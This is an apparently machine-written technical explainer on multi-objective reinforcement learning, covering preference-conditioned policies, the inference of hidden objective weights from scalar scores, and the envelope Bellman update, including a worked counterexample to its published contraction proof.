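# Inferring hidden objective weights from scalar rewards with a preference-conditioned reinforcement learning policy

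## The problem: several objectives, unknown weights and one score

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent's actions change its surroundings and earn it a numerical reward, and it tries to maximize the total reward over time. Most practical tasks have several objectives. The manager of a water reservoir, for example, wants hydroelectric power, water for irrigation and a low risk of floods, and improving one often worsens another. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a common workaround, which is to combine the objectives into one reward using hand-picked weights, train the agent, and retrain it with different weights if its behaviour is unsatisfactory.

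Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the rewards separate and leaves the choice of weights until after training. One way to do this is to train a single policy that takes the weights as an input, so that a user can change its behaviour by changing the weights. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) uses this approach to control humanoid robots.

The problem is harder when the agent isn't told the weights. It can make several attempts at a new task, but it receives only one overall score for each. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) proposed a method for this case. The method first trains one policy for all weights, then searches for the weight input that gives the best score on the new task.

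### A dialogue assistant with two objectives

The motivating case is a virtual assistant that handles requests in conversation. It has two objectives, success (the user gets what they asked for) and brevity. The implemented version is a hotline for information about restaurants in Cambridge. Each turn scores -1 for brevity, and a successful ending scores 20 for success. A dialogue can last at most 25 turns.

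The weight of each objective depends on the user. A driver who needs to know the next turning has little patience for follow-up questions, while someone asking about the weather may want the whole forecast. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with weights of 0.5 on success and 0.5 on brevity for the driver, and 0.7 and 0.3 for the weather request. The weights apply to the rewards in their raw units, so equal weights need not mean equal influence. In the restaurant task, a success is worth 20 saved turns at weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and about 47 at 0.7 and 0.3, which is more turns than any dialogue can have.

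Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant can adopt one of two styles. The thorough style succeeds in 90% of dialogues and takes 10 turns on average, which gives average totals of 18 on success and −10 on brevity. The brisk style succeeds in 65% and takes 4 turns on average, which gives 13 and −4. Under the weather weights, the thorough style is worth 0.7 × 18 − 0.3 × 10 = 9.6 and the brisk style 7.9. Under the driver's weights, the thorough style is worth 4 and the brisk style 4.5, so any single fixed style is the worse choice for one of these users.

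### The formal setting

The standard model of such tasks is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), which multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. A policy π gives the probability of taking each action in each state. A multi-objective Markov decision process differs only in its reward, which is a vector **r**(s, a) with one entry per objective.

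Adding up the discounted rewards of an episode, separately for each objective, gives the vector return:

r̂ = **r**₀ + γ**r**₁ + γ²**r**₂ + …

The environment or the policy usually involves some randomness, so the same policy produces different vector returns in different episodes. Its expected vector return is the average over episodes, and policies are compared using these averages.

The objective weights ω are non-negative numbers, one per objective, that sum to one. Many papers call them a preference or preference vector. The set of all such vectors is the weight simplex. For two objectives it is the interval from 0 to 1, since the second weight is one minus the first, and for three it is a triangle. Requiring the weights to sum to one doesn't change which policy is best, because multiplying all weights by the same positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number, as Alegre,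 Bazzan and da Silva point out in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022).

The scalar return, or utility, is the weighted sum ω·r̂. Weighting the rewards at each step and then adding them up gives the same result as adding them up first and weighting the total. For fixed weights, the problem therefore reduces to an ordinary one with the single reward ω·**r**, as Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues show in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014). The same property makes hidden weights hard to detect, because an agent that receives only the weighted reward faces what looks like any single-objective task and can't tell which objective a given point came from.

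The step-by-step identity generally fails for non-linear utilities. Linear weights, for their part, cannot express a strict ranking in which the first objective always wins. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) note in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* that linear weights are still the usual choice because they are simple to train with and easy to read.

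### Three policies and their regions

An environment with two objectives and three policies worth considering is enough to illustrate most of what follows. Let w be the weight on the first objective and 1 − w the weight on the second.

| Policy | Vector return | Utility | At w = 0.2 | At w = 0.5 | At w = 0.8 | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 10w | 2 | 5 | 8 | w ≥ 2/3 |
| B | (7, 6) | 6 + w | 6.2 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 4/11 ≤ w ≤ 2/3 |
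| C | (0, 10) | 10 − 10w | 8 | 5 | 2 | w ≤ 4/11 |

A and C are specialists, and B is a compromise. The thresholds come from setting two utilities equal. C and B tie when 10 − 10w = 6 + w, at w = 4/11 (about 0.364), and B and A tie when 6 + w = 10w, at w = 2/3. A and C also tie at w = 0.5, but B has a higher utility there, so that tie doesn't change which choice is best.

Roijers and colleagues graph such situations with the weight on the horizontal axis and each policy's utility as a straight line. The highest line at each weight gives the best attainable utility. As the weight increases, this utility falls along C until 4/11, rises gently along B until 2/3, and then rises steeply along A. Alegre and colleagues call the weights where the highest line changes "corner weights".

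Two sets of returns need to be kept apart. One vector return dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. The Pareto frontier contains the returns that no other return dominates. The convex coverage set contains the returns that are best for at least one choice of linear weights; Yang and colleagues write it as

CCS = { r̂ on the frontier : for some ω, ω·r̂ ≥ ω·r̂′ for every r̂′ on the frontier }.

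A, B and C belong to both sets. A fourth policy, D, has return (3, 8). Nothing in the table dominates it, since B is lower on the second objective and C on the first, so D is on the Pareto frontier. Its utility is 8 − 5w, which is not the highest at any w. Even at w = 4/11, where the best utility among the other policies is at its lowest, D reaches only 6.18 against 6.36. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls such a point "unsupported", the standard term for a Pareto-optimal point that no weighted sum selects. Anyone who wants D's balance has to specify it by some means other than linear weights. D may not be worth choosing, though, because an agent that picks at random before each episode, playing B with probability 3/7 and C otherwise, averages (3, 8.29), which dominates D.

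Definitions of the coverage set differ slightly. Hayes and colleagues define it as any set of policies that includes a best policy for every weight vector, so it can leave out policies that are only ever tied for best. For example, a policy with return (3.5, 8) lies on the line between B and C and is optimal only at w = 4/11, where it ties with both. Yang and colleagues' formula includes this policy, but Hayes and colleagues' definition allows us to leave it out without loss.

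The optimality region of a policy is the set of weights for which that policy is best. In the example, the regions are the three intervals in the last column. Specialists have long known the general properties of these regions, and Bachtler (2026) proves them in full in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (for minimisation, which only reverses the inequalities). Each rival policy adds one linear inequality that the weights must satisfy, so a region is convex and includes its boundary. The regions cover the whole simplex, and two of them can overlap only in a shared face. An unsupported policy such as D has an empty region. The proofs assume that every weight vector has a best policy and that a technical closedness condition holds. Any finite list of policies meets both assumptions.

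More objectives divide the weights into regions in the same way, but the regions are harder to draw. With three objectives, the possible weights form a triangle divided into polygons according to which outcome is best. One of Yang and colleagues' test environments has six objectives and 64 possible outcomes, each best for some weights, so the weights form a five-dimensional simplex divided into 64 regions.

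### What the agent observes, and when

The method has two phases, and the agent gets different information in each. In the learning phase, it sees the full reward vector after every action. There is no user yet and no correct set of weights. The training procedure repeatedly draws weights, and the agent practises acting well under each draw. One family of methods stores a separate policy for every region. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts that family with the approach of Yang and colleagues, who learn one conditioned policy π(a | s, ω) that takes both the state and the weights as input. Their training rule, the envelope update, uses what the network has learned under one set of weights to improve its estimates under another.

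In the adaptation phase the network stays fixed and the agent meets a new task in the same environment. There are two cases.

- **Given weights.** Someone states ω, and the agent feeds it into the network.
- **Hidden weights.** The task has weights ω* that the agent never sees. It receives only scalar rewards, which are the vector rewards already combined under ω*.

Yang and colleagues define a scalar reward at every step, but their search maximises a quantity that depends only on the discounted total, so one number per episode is enough. The agent picks a weight input, runs an episode with it and gets a score. Suppose ω* puts 0.5 on each objective in the three-policy example. With an input of w = 0.8, a well-trained network plays A, which scores 5 on average. With w = 0.5 it plays B, which scores 6.5, and with w = 0.2 it plays C, which also scores 5.

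In the older literature, "unknown weights" usually means weights that are unknown during planning but known before a policy must be chosen. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a public transport system that must balance delays against pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes from day to day. The planners compute their policies without knowing tomorrow's price, but they learn it before choosing a policy. Hidden weights are harder because the agent never learns them and must choose using only the scores.

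All of this assumes that ω* exists, meaning that the score is a weighted sum of the objectives the agent trained on. If the restaurant hotline's users also cared about politeness, and politeness was not among the objectives, the search would still return the weights that score best, but those weights might not describe what the users value.

### A good score is not the same as the right weights

When the weights are hidden, one can look for either a weight input that gives the policy its highest possible score or the hidden weights ω* themselves. Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that the agent can "automatically infer an underlying preference", which sounds like the second goal, but they optimise the expected return in the new task, which is the first.

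The three-policy example shows that the error in the estimated weight doesn't determine how much score the agent loses. Suppose ω* has w = 0.38 and the agent settles on an input of 0.65. The estimate is off by 0.27, over a quarter of the whole range, but the agent loses nothing because both weights lie in B's region and the network plays B for either. Now suppose the true weight is 0.66 and the agent settles on 0.68. The estimate is off by only 0.02, but it falls on the other side of the threshold, so the agent plays the wrong policy, A, and scores 6.6 instead of 6.66, which is still a small loss.

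So a high score is weak evidence of a good estimate. If inputs around 0.5 score best, the agent can infer only that w* is between 0.364 and 0.667, and comparing inputs for longer will not narrow that range. The size of the score can narrow it if the agent also knows B's vector return. For example, if B's expected score is 6 + w, an average of 6.5 means w = 0.5. In their supplementary material, Yang and colleagues give two reasons why their inferred weights differ from the true ones. The network's learned trade-offs are imperfect, and even with a perfect network "close preferences may correspond to the policies with the same expected returns". In this example, even weights as far apart as 0.38 and 0.65 lead to the same behaviour.

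If the agent only has to do well in the current task, B is the right choice and the exact weight doesn't matter. It matters when somebody wants to read the weights as a description of what a user values, or to use them in another setting. Suppose the true weight is 0.5, the agent's estimate is 0.65, and the environment changes so that a new policy with return (9, 3) becomes available. At 0.65 the new policy looks best, with 6.9 against 6.65 for B. At the true weight it is worth only 6 against 6.5 for B, so an error that was harmless among the original options now leads the agent to choose the wrong policy.

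Inverse reinforcement learning also infers an unknown reward, but it starts from demonstrations by an expert who already acts well under that reward. Yang and colleagues' agent has no demonstrations, so it must act for itself, and it receives only a score for each attempt. However, it already knows the objectives and has a policy it can use with any weights, so with m objectives it has only m − 1 numbers to find.

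In order, the task runs as follows:

1. Choose the objectives and set up the environment to return a separate reward for each.
2. Train one conditioned policy on these vector rewards, with weights from the whole simplex.
3. Check that changing the weight input changes the returns in the intended direction. If it does not, all inputs score alike and a search has nothing to go on.
4. In the new task, hold the network fixed and search the weight input for the setting with the highest scalar return.
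5. Work out which values of ω* are compatible with the result, and look for other evidence if the range is too wide for the purpose.

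## Designing one network for all weights

The learning phase has to produce good behaviour for every point of the weight simplex. The older approach trains a separate policy for each weight vector that matters, but this requires finding out which ones matter.

### A set of policies or a single network

Mossalam, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, solve that problem with optimistic linear support, a loop that repeatedly calls an ordinary single-objective learner. With the three policies A, B and C, the loop first trains at the two ends of the interval, finding C at w = 0 and A at w = 1. Their utility lines cross at the corner weight w = 0.5, where both are worth 5. If 10 is the highest value at each end, no policy can average more than 10 on either objective, so an undiscovered policy could be worth up to 10 at the corner, a possible gain of 5.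 Training there finds B, worth 6.5. B's line creates new corners at 4/11 and 2/3, with possible gains of about 1.09 and 1. Training at those two weights finds nothing better, so the loop ends after five training runs, the last two of which only confirmed that there were no more policies to find.

The possible gain is an upper bound only if each run finds the best policy for its weights. Deep reinforcement learning can't guarantee that, so Mossalam and colleagues use the possible gain only to decide which corner to try next. They also shorten later runs by starting each from a copy of the network trained at the nearest weights, with the last layer reset. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) applies this approach to power grids because it can build on single-objective algorithms that already handle the task.

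The number of networks needed grows with the number of regions. Covering the 64 regions of Yang and colleagues' six-objective environment would take at least 64 trained networks. Yang and colleagues add that calculating the corners is intractable with more than three objectives. Exact methods can scale even worse. *Provable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Generative Models* (2020) mentions an early one whose set of policies grows exponentially with the length of the task.

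In 2011, Castelletti, Pianosi and Restelli proposed a way to avoid a separate training run for each set of weights. They built on fitted Q-iteration, which estimates the Q-function by repeated regression on recorded experience. The Q-function gives the return an agent can expect if it takes a certain action in a certain state and acts well from then on. They made the weights an additional input to the regression. Yang and colleagues tested a version of this method on their six-objective environment, a binary tree with a different fruit at each of its 64 leaves. It got a coverage score of 0.197, where 1 means that the agent finds every best outcome and nothing else. Neural networks with the weights as input scored above 0.9. But Yang and colleagues used a linear model, while Castelletti and colleagues' 2012 paper used tree-based ones, so the low score may be due to the linear model.

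In *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2018) gave the weights to a deep network instead. Their agent steers a mining cart that collects two ores and burns fuel, while the prices change during training. The agent always knows the current prices, which serve as its weights. They measured regret, the gap between the best possible return and the one achieved. When prices changed rarely, a growing collection of separate networks and the single conditioned network had similar final regrets, 0.063 and 0.068. When prices changed all the time, the separate networks finished at 0.709 and the conditioned network at 0.064, because no separate network had time to converge before the next change. Yang and colleagues' learning phase resembles the second case, since it draws new weights for every episode.

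A single network has an advantage over separate ones because it shares parameters across weights. De las Heras Molins and colleagues point out that neighbouring weights often require similar behaviour, which separate networks each have to learn.

### One number or a vector for each action

For each action, a conditioned network can output either a single estimate of utility under the given weights or a vector of estimated returns, one per objective. With |A| actions and m objectives, the first design has |A| outputs and the second has |A| × m.

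Only the vector allows re-scoring under other weights. Suppose that at w = 0.5 the network estimates an action's return as (7, 6), which is worth 6.5. At w = 0.6 the same estimate is worth 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 6 = 6.6. This is the utility of taking the action and then acting as the agent would at w = 0.5, so if the estimate is accurate, the best policy for w = 0.6 is worth at least as much. The number 6.5 alone doesn't permit this calculation, because it could also stand for (6.5, 6.5) or (13, 0), which are worth 6.5 and 7.8 at w = 0.6. The envelope update relies on re-scoring because it compares estimates made for many different weights.

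A network with unweighted outputs still needs the weights as an input, because they determine how the agent will act later, and its later actions affect the return on every objective. Abels and colleagues tried learning the highest achievable return for each objective separately and weighting the results afterwards, but this did poorly in their tests. In the three-policy example, it would give (10, 10), worth 10 at equal weights, although no policy is worth more than 6.5 at those weights.

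In a fairly clean test of the two kinds of output, Abels and colleagues also trained one network with vector outputs and one with scalar outputs, both on weights drawn at random from those seen so far. Final regret was lower with vector outputs, at 0.102 compared with 0.253 when the weights changed rarely, and 0.149 compared with 0.267 when they changed constantly. A theoretical paper, *Near-Minimax Multi-Objective RL under Predictable Adversarial Preferences and Preference-Free Exploration*, gives a statistical reason for the same design. Combining past outcomes under a preference chosen later can make learning unreliable, so its method keeps a separate estimate for each goal until someone specifies a preference.

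Yang and colleagues' comparison is harder to interpret because they describe the baseline inconsistently. In the main text, they describe the baseline, which uses the scalarised update, as equivalent to Abels and colleagues' network, which outputs vectors. In the supplement, they give the baseline only |A| outputs, one scalar per action. If the supplement is right, the baseline differs from the envelope method in both its output and its update, so some of the envelope method's advantage may come from outputting vectors rather than from its update.

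The network joins the state and the weights into one input and passes it through four fully connected hidden layers, whose widths are 16, 32, 64 and 32 times the number of inputs. In the fruit tree, the state is a pair of coordinates and there are six weights, so the network has eight inputs, hidden layers of 128, 256, 512 and 256 units, and 12 outputs (two actions times six objectives). The dialogue network has three hidden layers, whose widths are 16, 32 and 32 times the number of inputs.

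For the video game Super Mario Bros., Yang and colleagues use an actor-critic method, in which one network (the actor) gives the probability of each action and another (the critic) estimates returns. The state is a stack of four game images, the actor chooses among seven actions, and the critic outputs a return for each of five objectives. The two networks share three convolutional layers that extract features from the images. Two fully connected layers then process these features together with the weights. Abels and colleagues also add the weights after the image layers. This makes sense because an enemy's position on the screen doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Yang and colleagues trained the Mario agent for about 10 hours with 16 parallel workers, each playing under different weights.

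### Drawing the training weights

The simplest way to choose training weights is to draw them uniformly from the simplex. Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras do this in PD-MORL (2022), according to *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Yang and colleagues draw from a Gaussian restricted to positive values and rescale each draw to sum to one. They call the result "nearly uniform".

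That is a fair description for two objectives. If the Gaussian is centred on zero, equal weights are twice as likely as weights at either end. With m objectives, however, the centre of the simplex is m^(m/2) times as likely as a corner, which is 216 times for six objectives. Uniform draws seldom come close to a corner either. With six objectives, the chance that any weight exceeds 0.9 is 6 in 100,000. Yet Yang and colleagues' tests of hidden weights put all the weight on one objective, which is a corner. A network can still behave well there if the best policy at the corner is also best over a large region around it.

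Other methods concentrate their draws on part of the simplex. CAPQL, the algorithm of Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, draws weights from a cone, within a certain angle of a chosen direction, so training favors that region over the rest. With two objectives, a cone extending 22.5 degrees to either side of equal weights would cover only w = 0.29 to 0.71. GPI-PD (Alegre and colleagues, 2023) maintains a support set of selected weight vectors and draws from that.

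A network can also forget what it learned for earlier weights. To prevent this, Abels and colleagues train on each stored transition twice, once under the current weights and once under randomly chosen earlier ones. With an ordinary replay memory and rare weight changes, leaving out the earlier weights raised the final regret from 0.184 to 0.316.

None of these distributions helps much if the objectives have very different scales. Suppose we record the second objective of the three-policy example in units a hundred times smaller, so the returns become A (10, 0), B (7, 600) and C (0, 1000). The policies are the same, but C is now best for every w up to 0.983, B is best from there to 0.995, and A is best above that. About 98% of uniform draws would train C, 1.2% B and 0.5% A. Mossalam and colleagues avoid this in their treasure-hunting task by rescaling both rewards to between 0 and 1.

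Rescaling the rewards changes what the weights mean, so inferred weights must be converted back to the original units. If the network trains on rewards divided by scales σᵢ, its input corresponding to hidden weights ωᵢ* is proportional to σᵢωᵢ*. Dividing each inferred weight by σᵢ and normalizing the results to sum to one reverses the change. Subtracting a constant from every reward is riskier. When episodes vary in length, as in dialogues, it adds a bonus or penalty for every extra step, which can change the best policy.

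### Later designs for continuous control

Yang and colleagues' method scores every action with a Q-network and takes the best, which suits a choice among seven buttons better than a robot's continuous motor commands. PD-MORL and GPI-PD therefore use TD3, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions. GPI-PD adds generalised policy improvement, in which the agent compares the actions its policies for several weight vectors would take and chooses the one with the highest value under the current weights. This is another use of re-scoring, so it also needs vector estimates.

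De las Heras Molins and colleagues adapt proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in one update. The actor and critic both receive the weights, and the critic outputs a value for each objective. The algorithm uses these values to compute an advantage for each objective, meaning how much better an action turned out than the policy's average in that state. It then updates the policy with the weighted sum of the advantages.

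Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the weights should be applied after PPO's clipping step, not before. Clipping limits how far an update changes the policy. Once an action's probability has risen or fallen by more than, say, 20%, PPO stops rewarding further movement in that direction. Their variant, D3PO, clips each objective's term separately and then applies the weights. Suppose an action has advantages of +2 and −2 and the weights are equal. Weighting first gives zero, so the action has no effect on the update. Weighting last also gives zero while the change in probability is within 20%. But if the probability has already risen by 30%, clipping removes the upward push from the +2 and leaves the downward push from the −2, so the update lowers the probability.

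The benefit of late weighting must therefore come from the clipping and D3PO's separate rescaling of each objective. Ambadkar and colleagues found that the objectives' gradients opposed each other in 36 to 53% of training steps, and that early weighting removed 60 to 65% of the total size of the advantages. Part of that reduction is harmless, because an action that gains 2 on one objective and loses 2 on the other is neutral for a user who weights them equally.

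D3PO also has a term that discourages the network from ignoring its weight input. For each training weight vector ω it generates a nearby one, ω′, and adds the penalty

(KL(π(·|s, ω) ‖ π(·|s, ω′)) − α‖ω − ω′‖₁)²,

where KL measures the difference between the two action distributions and α sets how much difference there should be. The penalty is lowest when behaviour changes in proportion to the weights. That conflicts with the structure of the problem, since B is the best policy for every w from 0.364 to 0.667 and nothing should change in between. Nor does the penalty depend on whether behaviour changes in the right direction, which the rest of the training has to ensure. In practice the combination worked well. On benchmarks with up to nine objectives, a single D3PO network outperformed ensembles of 200 networks under tight limits on training data.

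In *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train a conditioned policy to produce outcomes in the part of the Pareto frontier that matches the stated preference. They report significantly better control than earlier methods in environments with up to six objectives.

### Why returns jump at region borders

With linear weights, a small change in w can cause a large change in the returns of even a perfect network. The best return is B's (7, 6) when w is just below 2/3 and A's (10, 0) when w is just above it. At w = 2/3, A, B and any random mixture of the two are equally good, so the weights don't determine a single best return.

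When the user's hidden weights stay fixed and the agent varies the network's input, the score jumps. With a hidden weight of 0.5, it drops from 6.5 to 5 as the input rises past 2/3. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the best attainable utility is a convex, piecewise linear function of the weights, so it has no such jump, but that function describes a user whose weights change along with the input.

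One remedy is to add an entropy term, as CAPQL does, which rewards the agent for spreading its probability over several actions. Its mix of actions then shifts gradually as the weights change. Suppose the agent chooses among A, B and C, with an entropy coefficient of 1. The probability of each is then proportional to e raised to the power of its utility. At w = 0.6 the agent chooses B 62% of the time, A 34% and C 5%, for an average utility of 6.28, compared with 6.6 if it always chose B. A smaller coefficient reduces this loss but makes the transition at the border more abrupt.

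Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, replace the weighted sum instead. Their smooth Tchebycheff utility is

u(f, ω) = −τ log Σₖ exp(ωₖ(Iₖ − fₖ)/τ),

where f is the expected vector return, Iₖ is an upper limit on objective k, and τ controls the smoothing. As τ approaches zero, maximising u comes down to making the largest weighted shortfall, ωₖ(Iₖ − fₖ), as small as possible. The table compares this limiting case with linear weights in the three-policy example, with both upper limits at 10 and random mixtures allowed.

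| w | Best return, linear weights | Best return, Tchebycheff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0, 10) | (3.04, 8.26) |
| 0.5 | (7, 6) | (6.36, 6.36) |
| 0.66 | (7, 6) | (7.46, 5.07) |
| 0.68 | (10, 0) | (7.58, 4.85) |
| 0.8 | (10, 0) | (8.33, 3.33) |

The Tchebycheff returns move steadily along the frontier as w changes. At w = 0.2, they come close to the balance of policy D (3, 8), a policy that no linear weights could select.

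Kubo and colleagues prove that this holds generally for problems with finitely many states and actions. Each preference with strictly positive weights has exactly one best return, which is Pareto-optimal. If every weight is at least some δ > 0, the return also varies Lipschitz-continuously with the preference: changing the preference by a small amount ε changes the return by at most Lε, for some constant L.

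To find the best policy for a preference, their algorithm repeats two steps. It converts the current returns into temporary linear weights, giving more weight to objectives with large weighted shortfalls, and then improves the policy for those weights, with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy. Kubo and colleagues show that a version with linear weights and a permanent penalty for moving away from uniformly random actions corresponds to CAPQL. Their own penalty is relative to the latest policy, so it doesn't prevent the final policy from being optimal. The proofs don't cover neural networks, but the version that uses them had the best average rank for frontier coverage among recent methods on eight benchmark tasks.

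This continuity has a drawback when the hidden weights are linear, because the network's input no longer means the same thing as the weights behind the score. If the hidden weight is 0.5, the best return is B's. In the limiting case, a Tchebycheff network produces that return at an input of 4/7, so a search for the highest score would find the right behaviour but report the weight as 0.571. If the hidden weight is 0.8, the best return is A's, and the search would push the input towards 1.

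## The envelope Bellman update

Yang and colleagues train their network with a modified form of Q-learning. In the ordinary, single-objective form, the agent improves its estimates by looking one step ahead:

Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the states the action can lead to. We take the maximum because we assume the agent will choose the best action in s′. The right-hand side is the Bellman optimality operator, which turns any table of estimates into a new one. It is a contraction, meaning that if we apply it to two tables, the largest difference between them is multiplied by at most γ. Repeating the update therefore converges to the optimal values from any starting table.

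### Scalarised and envelope updates

A conditioned network with vector outputs produces a separate estimate for each set of weights. An update for weights ω can use only the vectors estimated under ω, or it can search those estimated under all weights.

The scalarised update, which Abels and colleagues use, considers only those stored under ω:

(S**Q**)(s, a, ω) = **r**(s, a) + γ E[**Q**(s′, a\*, ω)], where a\* maximises ω·**Q**(s′, a′, ω) over all actions a′.

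The envelope update searches the other weights too:

(T**Q**)(s, a, ω) = **r**(s, a) + γ E[**Q**(s′, a\*, ω\*)], where a\* and ω\* together maximise ω·**Q**(s′, a′, ω′) over all actions a′ and all weights ω′.

In the second formula ω always does the scoring. The other weights, ω′, only indicate where in the network a vector is stored.

The difference matters when the network has found good behaviour but stored it under the wrong weights. Suppose the next state has only one action, after which the agent can still get a return of (10, 0) or (0, 10). The network wrongly stores (0, 10) under ω = (0.8, 0.2) and (10, 0) under ω = (0.2, 0.8). We update the preceding state for ω = (0.8, 0.2), with no immediate reward and γ = 0.9.

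- The scalarised update sees only (0, 10), which is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2. Its target is (0, 9), worth 1.8.
- The envelope update also sees (10, 0), which is worth 8 under the same weights. Its target is (9, 0), worth 7.2.

The scalarised update can't produce the better target until correct estimates have propagated back from later states. The envelope update produces it immediately, and for (0.2, 0.8) it makes the opposite correction.

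The name "envelope" comes from geometry. *From Intents to Actions* (Demirel, Soldati and Wang, 2026) explains that the highest weighted sum over a set of vectors equals the highest weighted sum over the set's convex hull. The envelope update therefore always picks a vector from the outer edge of the set the network currently stores for the next state.

With exact calculations, both updates converge to the same utilities. For fixed ω, the scalarised update is the ordinary Bellman update with the reward ω·**r**, so it also converges to the best utility for those weights. Any advantage of the envelope update must be in how quickly or reliably it converges.

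### The convergence theorems and a gap in the proof

Yang and colleagues prove convergence by adapting the contraction argument to vectors. They define the distance between two sets of estimates as

d(**Q**, **Q**′) = the largest value of |ω·(**Q**(s, a, ω) − **Q**′(s, a, ω))| over all s, a and ω.

This distance is a pseudo-metric, because two different sets of estimates can be at distance zero. For example, (7, 6) and (13, 0) are both worth 6.5 at equal weights, so the distance doesn't distinguish them.

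- **Theorem 1 (fixed point).** Let **Q**\* give, for each ω, the return of a policy that is best for ω. Then the envelope update leaves **Q**\* unchanged.
- **Theorem 2 (contraction).** For any two sets of estimates, d(T**Q**, T**Q**′) ≤ γ d(**Q**, **Q**′).
- **Theorem 3 (convergence).** If T is a contraction, repeated updates from any starting point bring the distance to **Q**\* down to zero.

Theorem 1 holds for the utilities, which are what matter. They stay the same because no policy stored under other weights can have a higher utility under ω than the best policy for ω. Where policies tie, as A and B do at w = 2/3 in the three-policy example, the vectors can change.

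The proof of Theorem 2 has a gap. The distance d compares the estimates stored under ω only along ω, but the envelope update may take a vector stored under ω′ and score it with ω. The last step of the proof therefore requires a bound on |ω·(**Q**(s, a, ω′) − **Q**′(s, a, ω′))|, which d does not provide. The published justification for this step covers a change of action but not a change of weights.

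A small counterexample shows that the theorem is false as stated. It has one state that always leads back to itself, one action and zero reward. **Q** and **Q**′ are both (0, 0) under all weights except ω = (1, 0), where **Q** is (1, 0) and **Q**′ is (1, 5). Both vectors are worth 1 under that weight, so d(**Q**, **Q**′) = 0. When the estimates are updated for ω = (0, 1), the best vector stored in **Q** is worth 0, while the best in **Q**′ is (1, 5), which is worth 5. After discounting, the distance between the updated estimates is 5γ. The distance before the update was zero, so no contraction factor can make the inequality true.

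A NeurIPS reviewer of Yang and colleagues' paper wrote, "I could not verify that the theoretical results were correct", and asked about the later lines of this proof. The reviewer attributed this to skipped steps rather than an error, and raised the paper's score after the authors replied. There seems to be no published correction. *Provable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Generative Models* restates the contraction with the same distance, and Demirel and colleagues repeat the claim in 2026.

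Changing the distance doesn't solve the problem. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reuses Theorem 3 with a distance that compares every component of the vectors, so only identical tables are at distance zero. Under that distance, the envelope update can turn a small difference into a large one when two vectors nearly tie. At w = 2/3, a tiny change in the estimates can switch the chosen vector from (7, 6) to (10, 0), which produces a difference of 6γ in the second component after the update.

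### Why the utilities still converge

The conclusion of Theorem 3 still holds for the exact update, but it needs a different argument. Neither the counterexample above nor the argument below comes from a published source, so the steps are worth checking. The argument assumes that rewards and estimates are bounded and that every maximum is attained. Let u\* be the best attainable utility for a given state, action and ω.

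In the limit, the utilities are at least u\*. The envelope update maximises over every vector available to the scalarised update, and others, so the utility of its target is at least as high. Raising the estimates never lowers the result of a Bellman update, so this ordering persists when we repeat the update. After n envelope updates, the utility is at least what n ordinary Bellman updates under ω would give, and those converge to u\*.

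The estimated utilities can't stay above u\* either. Each update adds a real reward to a stored estimate, so after n updates an estimate consists of the expected rewards from n real steps, plus γⁿ times one of the original estimates (or an average of them). The policy behind those steps may switch between sets of weights, but an agent could carry it out, so it can't achieve a higher utility than the best policy for ω. The utility after n updates is therefore at most u\* + γⁿC, where the constant C depends on the size of the initial estimates and of the possible returns. As n grows, the upper and lower bounds both approach u\*.

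The upper half of the argument also implies that after many exact updates, each vector is close to the return of a real policy. An impossible vector such as (13, 0) therefore can't remain just because it has the right utility at equal weights.

A shorter argument gives the same result. Suppose we apply the envelope update once to every state, action and set of weights. For each set of weights ω, the update picks the vector that scores highest under ω from all those stored at the next state. The update for any other weights ω′ picks from the same collection, so its choice can't score higher under ω. After this pass, for any state and action, the vector stored for ω scores at least as high under ω as those stored for other weights. From then on, the envelope and scalarised updates produce the same utilities, and the inequality in Theorem 2 holds. In the counterexample, the distance goes from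 0 to 5γ, then to 5γ², 5γ³ and so on.

In the exact setting, then, the envelope update can beat the scalarised update only in the first full pass. A neural network never makes such a pass, because it trains on a few transitions at a time and only approximates its targets. Mismatches between weights and vectors therefore keep appearing, and the envelope update can keep correcting them. Yang and colleagues say that the envelope update can be more sample-efficient in theory, but their theorems don't address how much data either update needs. Another NeurIPS reviewer made the same objection.

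*Provable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Generative Models* gives a bound on the amount of data needed for problems with finitely many states and actions and a simulator that can sample any transition. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed to get within ε of the best utilities is mSA/((1 − γ)³ε²), where m is the number of objectives, S the number of states and A the number of actions. This is about m times the requirement for a single objective. The gap in Theorem 2 doesn't affect how this method converges, because it starts from the same estimate for all weights, so there are no mismatches at the start and its exact updates never create any. The absence of mismatches also means that the bound doesn't show that the envelope update needs less data than the scalarised one.

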